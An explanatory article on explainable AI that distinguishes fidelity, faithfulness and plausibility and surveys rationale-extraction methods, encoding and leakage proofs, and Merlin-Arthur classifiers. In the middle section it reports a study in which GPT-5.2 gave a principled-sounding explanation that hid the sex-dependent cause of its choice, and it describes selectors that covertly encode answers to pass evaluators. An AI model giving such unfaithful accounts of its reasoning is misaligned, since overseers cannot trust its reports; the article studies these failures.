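# Explanations trained to agree with the model rather than with the truth

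## What an explanation can be trained to agree with

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced its output. Training a neural network adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Those numbers mean little to people, so researchers call the model a black box. A second procedure produces an explanation to make the black box easier to understand. The explanation might be a small decision tree with roughly the same outputs, a highlighted phrase in a document, or a score for each feature of the input. With language models, it is often a paragraph the model writes about itself.

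The idea is decades old. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that feeds a trained network real and invented inputs, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a decision tree to classify inputs the same way. They measured each tree's accuracy, the percentage of test examples it classified correctly, and its fidelity, the percentage on which its class matched the network's. On US congressional voting records, the network's accuracy was 92.2%, the tree's accuracy was 90.8%, and the tree's fidelity was 95.9%.

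Many later methods use the second kind of score as a training goal, rewarding the explainer when something derived from its explanation matches the black box. The effect of this reward depends on what the explanation has to match and on who or what does the matching.

### One loan, four different facts

Suppose a lender runs a model on old loans whose outcomes it already knows. One borrower repaid a modest loan in full, but the model predicts default. An engineer edits the borrower's file and finds that the number of open bank accounts drove the prediction. The borrower has nine, and when the engineer changes this to three, the model predicts repayment. But the loan officer is shown the explanation "income low relative to amount requested" and finds it sensible.

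The true answer here is "repaid" and the model's answer is "default". The nine accounts cause the model's answer, while the income convinces the officer. Any of these four can change while the others stay the same. If the borrower had in fact defaulted, the model would have been right for a bad reason. If the screen had shown the nine accounts, the officer might have found the explanation strange, which would have been the first useful clue that something was wrong with the model.

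*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard names for two of the relevant properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. The income explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect this combination may be the worst case when, for example, a judge reads the explanation of a reoffending score and takes it for the model's real grounds. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can obscure a model's reliance on spurious correlations.

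Fidelity is narrower, applying only to explanations that can yield predictions. It is the share of cases in which those predictions match the model's. Suppose the lender replaces the text on the screen with a rule that predicts default whenever income is below a third of the loan, and that people with many accounts tend to have low incomes, so the rule matches the model's output for 95 borrowers in 100. The rule has 95% fidelity, but it is a false account of the model's reasoning because the model never uses income.

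Jacovi and Goldberg trace the habit of treating fidelity as evidence of faithfulness to an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. It is fairly safe to infer different reasoning from different predictions, since a rule that gives different outputs from the model cannot be a complete description of it. But the loan example shows that matching predictions don't guarantee matching reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same language model can give different outputs on different runs of an identical input, which makes even the first inference less secure for these models.

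*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that separates faithfulness from giving the correct argument for the task. For example, an economist's excellent account of why people default on loans does not explain a particular lender's model.

Terminology varies across the literature. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, complain that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, and they group faithfulness and fidelity under one heading. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, define fidelity as a degree of faithfulness. Treating fidelity as a simple count of matching outputs follows *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), which defines it as accuracy, treating the black box's outputs as the correct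 answers.

### Two objectives that differ by one symbol

The agreement objective is the quantity

E[ d( g(e(x)), f(x) ) ]

and training tries to make it small. Here x is an input, such as the borrower's file. The model is f, so f(x) is its output, "default". The explainer is e, and e(x) is the explanation it produces for that file. The letter g stands for the reader, meaning whatever turns the explanation back into a prediction: another network, a fixed formula or a person. The function d measures disagreement, for instance 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and E is the average over all inputs. With that choice of d, fidelity is one minus the whole expression.

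The truth objective is

E[ d( g(e(x)), y ) ]

where y is the correct answer, "repaid". Everything else is the same.

The two objectives agree for every borrower the model gets right, because f(x) equals y, and differ only on the model's mistakes. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) compares a similar pair of equations and describes the dilemma they create, which it credits to a 2004 critique by Zhou. When the black box is wrong about an input, moving the copy towards the black box's answer worsens its score against the truth, while moving it towards the truth worsens its score against the black box.

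The same choice appears in current work. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuild predictions from an explanation by adding up the effects it assigns to each feature, then score the result on unseen data against either the real outcome or the black box's output. They deliberately fit nothing except an overall level, because a flexible learner that turned explanations into predictions could recover patterns the explanation never contained, and the explanation would score better than it should.

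They also warn that some agreement with the model carries no information about the explanation. One popular method, SHAP, gives each feature a score, and the scores for an input always add up to the model's output minus its average output. Someone might predict the output for a new input by averaging these totals over nearby cases. The predictions would track the model fairly well, but they would stay the same if someone replaced the individual scores with fabricated ones that had the same totals, because the predictions depend only on the totals.

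Neither objective includes a term for the cause of f(x), so any faithfulness in the trained explanations must come from something else, such as limits on what e may produce or on what g may do with it. The objectives also leave out plausibility, unless g is a person.

### What has to match, and who checks

The label "trained to agree with the model" fits some well-known methods badly, and rationale extraction is the main example. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) used beer reviews whose writers had also given star ratings for aspects such as look and smell. One network, the selector, picks a few words from the review. A second, the predictor, receives only those words and predicts the ratings. The stated goal is for the selected words to lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. However, the loss compares the prediction with a true label, the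 reviewer's own rating, and adds penalties for selecting many words or scattered ones. The agreement in this method is between the selector and the predictor, which are trained jointly to work well as a pair.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses almost the same setup with a different target. Its method, L2X, starts from a finished model and trains the selector and predictor together to reproduce that model's output probabilities, without using true labels. Training therefore rewards L2X for reproducing the model's errors, whereas the beer-rating method penalizes its selector and predictor for getting ratings wrong.

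In both, the reader is trained together with the selector, so the selector can encode the answer in its choice of words. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, built an independent evaluator, EVAL-X, which learns to predict from randomly chosen parts of the input and so can't learn the selector's encoding. They note that the underlying goal can refer to real data or to a trained model, so choosing the target is a separate decision from making the evaluator independent. Even a fully independent evaluator can score an explanation by its agreement with the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

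That is how simulatability tests work: a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 language models, among them versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, answer questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explain the answer. Five predictor models then guessed what the first model would answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible,

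(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

and it came to between 11% and 37%. That is decent evidence that the explanations carry real information about the models' behaviour. It is no evidence that the diagnoses are right. A model that misdiagnoses both patients for the same clearly stated reason can earn full marks. (Some predictors also belong to the same families as the models under test, so "independent" here means only that nobody trained them together with the explainer for the task.) *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test with human users as well as language-model judges.

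An explanation can also be trained to agree with a model's internal state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer to put an internal state into words and a reconstructor to rebuild the state from those words.

| Method | What the explanation must match | Judge | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
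| Decision-tree copy (Craven and Shavlik) | Model's output | None; the tree predicts by itself | Training |
| Rationale extraction (Lei and colleagues) | True label | Co-trained reader | Training |
| L2X (Chen and colleagues) | Model's output | Co-trained reader | Training |
| Natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Internal state | Co-trained reader | Training |
| EVAL-X (Jethani and colleagues) | True label or model's output | Independent evaluator | Testing |
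| Rebuilt predictions (Selbæk and Hammer) | True outcome or model's output | Fixed formula | Testing |
| Simulatability (Mayne and colleagues) | Model's other answers | Independent evaluators | Testing |
| Simulatability with users (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*) | Model's other answers | Humans and language models | Testing |

A human judge can reward explanations that don't reflect how the model works. In an example invented by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the explanations that look better and make better decisions, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any of its answers.

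### Why an explanation should copy mistakes

For a model that will stay in use, there is a strong case for choosing f(x) over y as the target. In the earlier example of the borrower who repaid, a rule that predicts "repaid" matches what the borrower did but not what the model predicted. A lender who reads that rule to learn what the model does with such files will be misinformed, and the model will go on refusing similar people.

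Bewley distinguishes two reasons for training a copy of a black box, and sees no coherent middle ground between them. The first is to replace the black box with a simpler model, in which case only accuracy matters. The second is to study the black box, which requires fidelity to it and makes accuracy a distraction. For this second purpose, he calls a copy that generalises better than the original an "actively bad result", because it can obscure the original's limitations.

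Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion about evaluation. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct labels, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. A test that relies on correct labels rewards explanations for matching what people think the model should have done.

Research on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, confirms that agreeing with a model and being accurate are separate in practice. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports students whose predictions differ a good deal from their teachers', and notes that when a model learns from a copy of itself, the mismatch can accompany better performance on new data. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation in language models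 between agreeing with the teacher and performing well. Engineers who want a good student can ignore the mismatch, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the student to describe the teacher.

The argument for agreement holds up as long as the reader knows that the explanation describes the model. If a loan officer reads "nine open accounts" as a fact about who repays loans, the explanation's agreement with the model, however close, can't support that conclusion.

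### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested how the right target for an explanation depends on its purpose. They studied the Shapley value, the game theory concept behind SHAP. It gives each player a share of the team's winnings equal to the average amount that player adds across every order in which the players could join. When it is applied to a model, the features are the players and the output is the winnings.

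The interventional version fills in features that have not been added yet without regard to the known ones, while the observational version uses values that usually accompany the known ones. If income and number of accounts go together, the observational version gives income some credit for the lender's prediction even though the model never uses income. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider that a defect. They ask every method to satisfy a "Dummy" axiom, under which a feature the model ignores gets zero credit, and they give an example of a diabetes model that ignores seven of its ten features, where the observational method still gives credit to all seven.

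Chen and colleagues reply that it depends on what the explanation is for. In their first experiment, they trained a model on LendingClub data to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and reset the top features to their average values one at a time. The model's predicted risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because resetting a feature in a linear model of this type changes the score by exactly that feature's interventional value, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment also measures only the model's output, so it shows that an applicant who follows the advice gets a better score but doesn't test whether they become more likely to repay. It is still the right experiment for someone who wants to know why the bank refused them.

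The second used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random out of 1,000 and built an artificial drug response from them, so they knew the true causes. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. This time the observational version found more of the 40, because it gave credit to genes the model had dropped. A biologist looking for drug targets would want those genes on the list. Applying the interventional version to a model that itself spreads credit across correlated genes worked about as well, and took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

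They conclude that explanations true to the model suit most uses of explainable AI. The dispute continues. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), one camp recommends the interventional version for almost everything, and another rejects it for risk management because it runs the model on combinations of features that never occur in reality.

"True to the data" is also too strong a description, because the observational formula averages the model's output, f(x), and doesn't use the outcome, y. *FADO* (2026) makes the related point that both versions explain the fitted predictor and neither identifies the process that generated the data; Shapley methods that aim to explain that process need information about its causal structure first. The leukaemia experiment gave good results partly because the model had learned something true.

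### Locking in an error and hiding it

An explanation that agrees with the model can do two kinds of harm. It locks in an error when it repeats the error, or when training on it makes the error more likely in future. It hides an error when nothing in it would let a reader discover that the model is wrong.

An explanation can lock in a model's mistake without hiding it, or the reverse. "Default, because of nine open accounts" repeats the model's mistake about the borrower but shows the bad reason. "Default, because of low income" repeats the mistake and hides it. Bewley's over-accurate copy predicts "repaid", so it doesn't lock in the mistake, but anyone who studies the copy will never learn that the model fails on such borrowers. Surrogates that conceal a model's bias are also examples of hiding.

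Mayne and colleagues describe a dilemma given to GPT-5.2 in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model drove on, and its explanation was that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the explanation hides a cause rather than an error, but it would mislead a reader in the same way. Across the models they examined, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess.

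The agreement rate limits how many of a model's errors a copy can avoid. Suppose a model is right on 80 cases in 100, and a copy agrees with it on 95. The copy's accuracy can range from 75%, if the model is right on all 5 cases where they differ, to 85%, if the model is wrong on all 5 and the copy is right. Because they differ on only 5 cases, the copy repeats at least 15 of the model's 20 errors. A reviewer who looks for errors only where the two disagree will inspect 5 cases and miss at least 15 errors.

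More generally, the share of all cases on which the copy repeats a mistake is at least the agreement rate minus the model's accuracy. Craven and Shavlik's voting figures allow a more precise count. Because there are only two parties to choose from, the tree must be right whenever it disagrees with a wrong network, so the agreement rate and the two accuracies determine how many errors they share. Per 1,000 records, the network makes 78 errors. The tree repeats about 64 of them, or five in six, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 37, and adds some 28 of its own. In their experiment on promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the tree agreed with the network on only 85.7% of cases, less than the network's accuracy of 90.6%. By the same arithmetic, it repeated about four in ten of the network's errors.

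## What proofs show about rewarding agreement

A decision tree that copies a network makes its own predictions, and anyone who has the tree can trace them from top to bottom. Rationale extraction reveals less, because a reader sees only the part of the input that the selector passed to the predictor. Several groups have worked out what a selector and predictor would do if training succeeded perfectly. Their proofs show that correct answers don't guarantee that the part the reader sees contains the reasons for them.

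### The joint objective

Jethani and colleagues write the shared goal of the two networks as making this quantity large:

E[ log p(y | m(x, s)) − λ R(s) ]

Here x is the input and s is the set of features the selector picks from it, such as words or pixels. m(x, s) is the input with everything else blanked out, and p is the probability the predictor gives to the answer y. The logarithm is 0 when the predictor is certain and right, and falls as it gives y less probability. R(s) is a penalty on the amount selected, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and E is the average over inputs. The INVASE method penalizes every selected feature in this way. L2X has a fixed limit on the number of features instead of a penalty.

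The mathematics is the same whether y is a true label or a model's output, but the simplest of the results below assumes that the input determines the answer. An ordinary classifier meets this assumption because it always assigns the same class to the same input. True labels often don't, since two borrowers with identical files can behave differently. The result therefore fits best when the explanation is trained to agree with a model.

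### The first word or the last word

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a strategy in which the selector shows the first word of a review if the review is positive and the last word if it is negative.

"This beer pours a gorgeous amber" becomes "This" followed by blanks, and "Flat and sour, so we left it on the table" becomes blanks followed by "table". The predictor is right every time just by checking whether the remaining word comes first or last, though neither "This" nor "table" expresses sentiment.

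The joint objective gives this strategy an excellent score. With λ = 0.1 and a penalty of one per word, the score is log 1 − 0.1 = −0.1. A selector that shows three relevant words, from which the predictor gives the answer 95% probability, scores log 0.95 − 0.3, or about −0.35. A selector that shows relevant words can match the strategy's score only on reviews where a single word makes the answer certain.

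Suppose the target is now the output of an existing model, and that model labels "Just what I needed, another beer that tastes of cardboard" positive. The selector shows only "Just", the predictor outputs "positive", and the two agree perfectly with the model. A reader shown "what I needed" might have noticed that the model had missed the sarcasm, but a reader shown only "Just" could not.

### One selected feature can carry the class

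Lemma 1 of Jethani and colleagues extends the trick to any number of classes if the input determines the answer, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty rises with each extra feature selected. The selector and predictor that maximise the joint objective then select at most one feature per input.

The proof relies on counting the patterns a selector can send to the predictor. With D features, a selector that shows at most one of them can send D + 1 patterns: one for each feature, and one with everything blank. If there are no more than D classes, each class can have its own pattern. The selector works out the class from the full input and sends the matching pattern, and the predictor learns which pattern stands for which class, without needing the value of the selected feature. Prediction is perfect, so any pair of networks that shows more features incurs a larger penalty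 without predicting any better.

For example, the images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection have 784 pixels and fall into ten classes. Showing at most one pixel allows 785 patterns, and ten would be enough, one for each class.

The lemma shows that a short explanation isn't evidence that the answer depends on very little of the input. The one selected feature could still be relevant, since an explanation showing a single pixel that really determined the class would score just as well. The lemma describes the optimum, which real training may not reach.

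When the answer is uncertain, the selector can also pass on probabilities. Lemma 3 of the same paper again counts patterns, but matches each one to a set of class probabilities. Selecting at most two pixels of an MNIST image allows 307,721 patterns, enough to convey the model's confidence in very fine steps. This matters for L2X because it learns to reproduce a model's probabilities. But Lemma 3 shows only that such a pair of networks exists, not that training will favor it.

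### The feature that decides which rule applies

A selector can also show features that matter and still leave out an important one. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are the useful evidence, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. They call troponin a control flow feature because its only role is to determine which other features matter.

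Their Lemma 2 shows that the best selector under the joint objective leaves out such branching features. It assumes that the answer follows a branching tree, that each branch ends in its own distinct set of features, and that the penalty again rises with the amount selected. The proof compares a selector that includes both the branching feature and the features at the end of the branch with one that includes only the features at the end. Because those features are distinct for each branch, the predictor can identify the branch from them. Both selectors therefore allow equally good predictions, but the second incurs a smaller penalty.

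If two branches used the same features, the predictor could no longer tell them apart this way and the argument would fail.

Suppose the lender's model assesses employees by salary and the self-employed by bank balance, and wrongly treats people on parental leave as self-employed. An explanation that shows a low bank balance is accurate but incomplete. The mistake occurred when the model chose between salary and bank balance, and the training objective has removed that step from the explanation.

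### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn these cases into one definition. It compares two probabilities of an answer:

p(y | the shown values)

p(y | the shown values, and the fact that the selector chose to show them)

An explanation method encodes if, for some set of explanations that has a positive chance of occurring, the answer depends on the selector's choice even after conditioning on the values shown. In the beer example, perhaps half of all reviews that begin with "This" are positive, but all the reviews for which the selector shows "This" are positive.

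The words a selector shows can also look like convincing evidence to a reader. Puli and colleagues imagine reviews that mention both a film and the reviewer's day. The selector detects "not great" in the part about the film but shows "terrible" from the part about the day, because that word is more strongly linked to bad reviews in general.

Their main example uses three fair coins, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the answer copies a with 90% probability, and if c is 0, it copies b with 90% probability. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c. Someone who learns only that a is 1 should give the answer 1 a probability of 70%, because half the time a is irrelevant. Someone who also knows the rule for which coin the explanation shows can infer that c is 1 and should raise that probability to 90%, and the encoding is this 20-point increase.

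Explanations that don't encode have a property Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", meaning they give no information about the answer beyond what the shown values give. This property is weaker than faithfulness. A selector that shows the same feature for every input can't encode, because its choice never varies. In the loan example, a selector that always shows income would have this property even though the model never uses income.

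### Scores that rank encoding too high

A good evaluation might catch encoding afterwards. Puli and colleagues set two requirements for an evaluation. The weaker is that its top-scoring explanations don't encode, and the stronger is that every explanation that doesn't encode scores above every one that does.

They prove that two scores, ROAR and FRESH, fail even the weaker demand. As they formalise them, both scores test whether anyone can predict the answer from the features the explanation left out, and the less those features help, the better the score. In the coin example, when the explanation shows a, it leaves out b and c. The value of b is then irrelevant, and c by itself doesn't help predict the answer, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible score.

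(Jethani and colleagues describe ROAR differently, as retraining a predictor on the selected features. They reach the same verdict, because the retrained predictor can learn the code.)

EVAL-X, the independent evaluator from Jethani and colleagues, does better because it predicts from the shown values as if the choice of features carried no information. Puli and colleagues prove that explanations with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encode. But reaching that score can require showing several features, and people usually want short explanations. If an explanation may show only one coin, the encoding explanation scores −0.44, while always showing c scores −0.69. Puli and colleagues also prove that no one-coin explanation scores higher than the encoding one.

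Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about y in the choice of features, given their values)

The penalty is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. Working out the scores for four explanations of the coins, with α = 5, gives:

| Explanation shows | Encodes? | Leftovers predict the answer? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | Yes | No | −0.44 | −0.95 |
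| c, plus a or b depending on c | No | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Always a | No | Yes | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | Yes | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough weight α ranks the non-encoding one higher. The α required depends on the pair, and the proof doesn't give a single value that works for every pair. In the coin example, an α of about 2.5 is enough to rank the encoding explanation below "always c", but an explanation that leaked only a little could need a much larger α.

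It is also debatable whether "always c" should rank above the encoding explanation. On its own, c gives no information about the answer, while the encoding explanation at least shows the coin that the answer copies. STRIPE-X is good at detecting hidden information but poor at identifying which explanation is more useful.

Both scores also rely on probabilities that another network, the evaluator, has to estimate. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which the evaluator wrongly treats one noise feature as a sure sign of the answer 1 and another as a sure sign of 0. A selector can then get a perfect EVAL-X score by showing whichever noise feature gives the right answer.

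The same reasoning reveals a gap in REAL-X, the training method Jethani and colleagues propose as a remedy. REAL-X trains the predictor on random selections, which stops it from learning the selector's code, but it still penalizes the selector for every feature it shows. In the coin example, showing the second coin raises the prediction score by about 0.12. If the penalty per coin exceeds that, the selector does better by leaving c out.

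### Leakage, a stricter condition

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives nearly the same definition under the name "label leakage". A selector has label leakage if, given the values shown, knowing its choice changes the probability of the answer. The paper also defines feature leakage, where knowing the choice changes the probabilities of the hidden values.

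A small example has both. Two features are each 0 or 1, and the answer is their sum. The selector follows this code:

| Features | Shown to the predictor | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First feature, value 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | Second feature, value 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Second feature, value 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each display occurs for only one input, so the predictor can recover both features and always get the sum right. Yet the selector shows only three of the eight values in the table. Because the features are independent, the predictor would have to see both to know their sum if there were no leakage.

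Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage if and only if its probability of making a given selection depends only on the values in that selection. This condition is stricter than requiring that the selector not encode. Puli and colleagues describe a selector that chooses between two features according to a third, which is pure noise. Its choice reveals something about the hidden noise, which is feature leakage, but it doesn't encode, because the noise is unrelated to the answer. That leak is harmless to someone who only worries that the choice of features secretly conveys the answer. The practical advantage of the stricter condition is that a designer can guarantee it by controlling which inputs the selector has access to.

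### Faithful by definition and still misleading

The usual defence of rationale extraction is that it is faithful by construction, because the predictor received only the highlighted words, so those words must be what it used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, accept this premise but argue that the explanation can still mislead people.

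They call an explanation "Trojan" when it carries information in a way its readers wouldn't expect. The position of the highlight may give away the answer, as in the beer example. The selector may highlight commas for one class and full stops for another. Or it may highlight evidence for every class but one, so that a lack of evidence signals the remaining class. In each case, the predictor did use only the highlighted text, but readers wrongly assume that it used the text's meaning.

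They also checked whether highlight positions carry information in practice. With Lei and colleagues' method on film reviews, a separate classifier that saw only the positions matched the model's decision 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They point out that this shows only that the method doesn't prevent the predictor from using the positions, not that the predictor used them.

The highlighted words can even be relevant and convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg invent this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and the people who marked up examples for it avoided highlighting country names. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii"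 would flip the answer, but a reader of the explanation would think the system had given too much weight to "disappointed".

This is why they reject plausibility as a solution. Rewarding the selector for highlights that people find convincing would favour "disappointed" over "Iran", even though highlighting "disappointed" hides the problem.

Their remedy, which they call predict-select-verify, reverses the order. The predictor first decides from the full text. The selector then looks for a highlight from which the same predictor reaches the same decision, and the system verifies that it does. The selector can no longer steer the decision, since the predictor has already made it, and the reader knows that the highlight is enough to support it. Because the predictor must also handle partly hidden text, they train it on random highlights as well as full reviews.

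This guarantee is useful, but it does not ensure that the highlight contains everything the predictor relied on. If the predictor labels the review negative because of "Iran" but would also do so from "disappointed" alone, then highlighting only "disappointed" passes the check. The check also compares the highlight with the model's decision, so a highlight can pass even when that decision is wrong.

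### A third player who reads the leftovers

Yu and colleagues respond to the first-word trick by adding another network, the complement predictor, which is trained to infer the answer from the unselected words. The selector is now trained to help the ordinary predictor while leaving the complement predictor as little useful information as possible. The first-word trick leaves all the words about the beer's taste and colour unselected, so the complement predictor can easily infer the answer, and the selector is penalised.

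Yu and colleagues want a rationale to meet three conditions. It must allow predictions as good as those made from the full text. The rest of the text must leave more uncertainty about the answer than the rationale does, by at least a set amount. And the rationale must be short, with its words in a few unbroken runs. They prove in their Theorem 1 that a selector meeting all three conditions is a global optimum of their training objective. The proof matches each condition to a term in the objective that reaches its minimum when the condition holds. It assumes that both predictors are powerful enough to use all the information they get. The result is useful only if some selector can meet all three conditions at once.

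The theorem rules out the first-word trick but not encoding in general. In the coin example, showing a or b depending on c allows the best possible predictions, because the position of the visible coin reveals c. What is left hidden doesn't help with prediction, and a rationale can't be shorter than one coin. This explanation therefore meets all three conditions if the required gap in uncertainty is at most about 0.37, the gap between a coin toss and a 90% guess. An explanation that also showed c would meet them too, if the length limit allowed it, but the objective doesn't favor it.

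### Choosing features without seeing the rest

Oosterhuis and colleagues prevent leakage by restricting the selector's input. Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), starts with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector chooses whether to stop or reveal more features, using only those already revealed. It can't hide a feature again.

A selector built this way provably cannot leak. The probability of ending with a given selection depends on the steps that led there, and each step used only features in that selection, so hidden values cannot affect that probability. For the coins, SUWR can reveal c first and then a or b, depending on c, so the reader sees all the relevant information.

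The drawback is that the selector has to choose its first feature in the same way for every input, because it has no information about the input yet. This works well for medical records, where troponin is always in the same field. It looks much less suitable for reviews, where the fifth word might be "the" in one and "disgusting" in the next.

A selector that avoids leakage can't use a feature's value to decide whether to show that feature, at least when it may show only one feature and every combination of values is possible. Suppose the chance of showing a went up when a was 1. The chance of showing something else would have to go down, so that choice would leak information about a even when a stayed hidden. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR covers every leak-free selector when all combinations are possible. The method also needs a new calculation at each step, which takes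 a lot of computation for inputs with many features, though it can reveal several at once.

They argue that SUWR's explanations are guaranteed to be faithful because its predictions use only the visible features. That holds when SUWR itself makes the decision. If someone trains it to copy another model's outputs, the explanations are guaranteed to be faithful to SUWR but not to the model it copies.

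### A hostile prover

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) borrows an idea from interactive proofs, in which a verifier checks evidence from an untrusted source. The classifier, Arthur, receives only a few features of each input. These are chosen either by Merlin, a selector meant to lead Arthur to the right class, or by Morgana, a selector meant to lead it to a wrong one. Arthur gets no information about which selector chose the features, and it can output "Don't know!" instead of a class.

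The first-word trick fails in this game. If Arthur calls a review positive whenever he is shown only its first word, Morgana can fool him by showing him the first word of a negative review. He has to stop trusting first words, and Merlin has to find words that are rare in reviews of the other class.

The game also catches a case that the complement predictor misses. Suppose the coins have no noise, so the answer always equals a or b, and Merlin shows whichever one c points to. Whenever a and b differ, which is half the time, Morgana can make Arthur answer wrongly by showing him the other coin.

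Two measurable quantities describe how well the game is going. Completeness is how often Arthur is right with Merlin's features, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to fool him. Writing ε_c and ε_s for the two error rates, Theorem 2.11 puts a floor under the precision of Merlin's features. Precision here is the chance that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class:

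precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B)

B measures how unequal the two classes are in size. α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's at finding features that sway Arthur (it is unrelated to the α in STRIPE-X). κ measures a property of the data called asymmetric feature correlation.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with pictures of fish and fruit. The first class has six pictures with a single, different fruit in each, and one picture with six fish. The second has six pictures with a single fish in each, and one with all six fruits. Each fruit appears once in each class, so an apple is no evidence of the class. But Merlin and Arthur can agree that fruit means the first class and fish means the second, and be right on 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can exploit this code only on the two pictures with six objects. In this example, κ is 6. They note that the three-player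 game of Yu and colleagues fails on the same kind of data.

The floor on precision depends heavily on κ. Suppose both error rates are 5%, the classes are equal in size, and Morgana is as capable as Merlin. The floor is 90% with κ = 1, 71% with κ = 6, and about 44% with κ = 20, which is too low to guarantee better than chance.

Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. They conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to discover features that exploit a large κ. The theorem also covers only two classes and assumes that every input has one definite class. A weak Morgana makes soundness look better than it is. This last problem is manageable for small tables, because a computer can try all 3,432 ways to choose seven features out of 14, but it can't try every combination for images.

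A small experiment matched the theory's predictions. Wäldchen and colleagues used census records to train Arthur, the classifier, to accept men and reject women. Merlin could show Arthur one feature per person and was penalised for showing "sex". When they ignored soundness, Merlin learned a code, showing "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and Arthur continued to discriminate. When they required high soundness, Merlin showed "sex" despite the penalty. Under a heavier penalty he hid it, and accuracy fell to 45%. They had first removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the data because these features are so closely tied to sex that Merlin could have used them without a code.

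They suggest that auditors could use the method on commercial hiring systems, bringing their own Morgana to test soundness. The reference answers would be the system's own past decisions. An auditor could then learn with some confidence which features go with being hired, provided their Morgana was about as powerful as the company's Merlin. To find out whether the company had hired the right people, the auditor would need records of how both the hired and the rejected applicants went on to perform.

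## Experiments with extracted rationales and selected features

Lei and colleagues trained their selector and predictor on beer reviews drawn from a set of about 1.5 million on the website BeerAdvocate. The reviews averaged 145 words, and reviewers had rated each beer's appearance, smell, taste and palate (how it feels in the mouth). Training used only these ratings, with no labels showing which words to select. The researchers checked the selector's choices on 994 reviews in which an earlier team had marked the aspect each sentence discusses. They counted a selected word as correct if it came from a sentence about the right aspect.

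By this measure, 96.3% of the words selected for appearance were correct, as were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. For another method, which selected words by the importance weights a network assigns them while reading, the figures were 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%.

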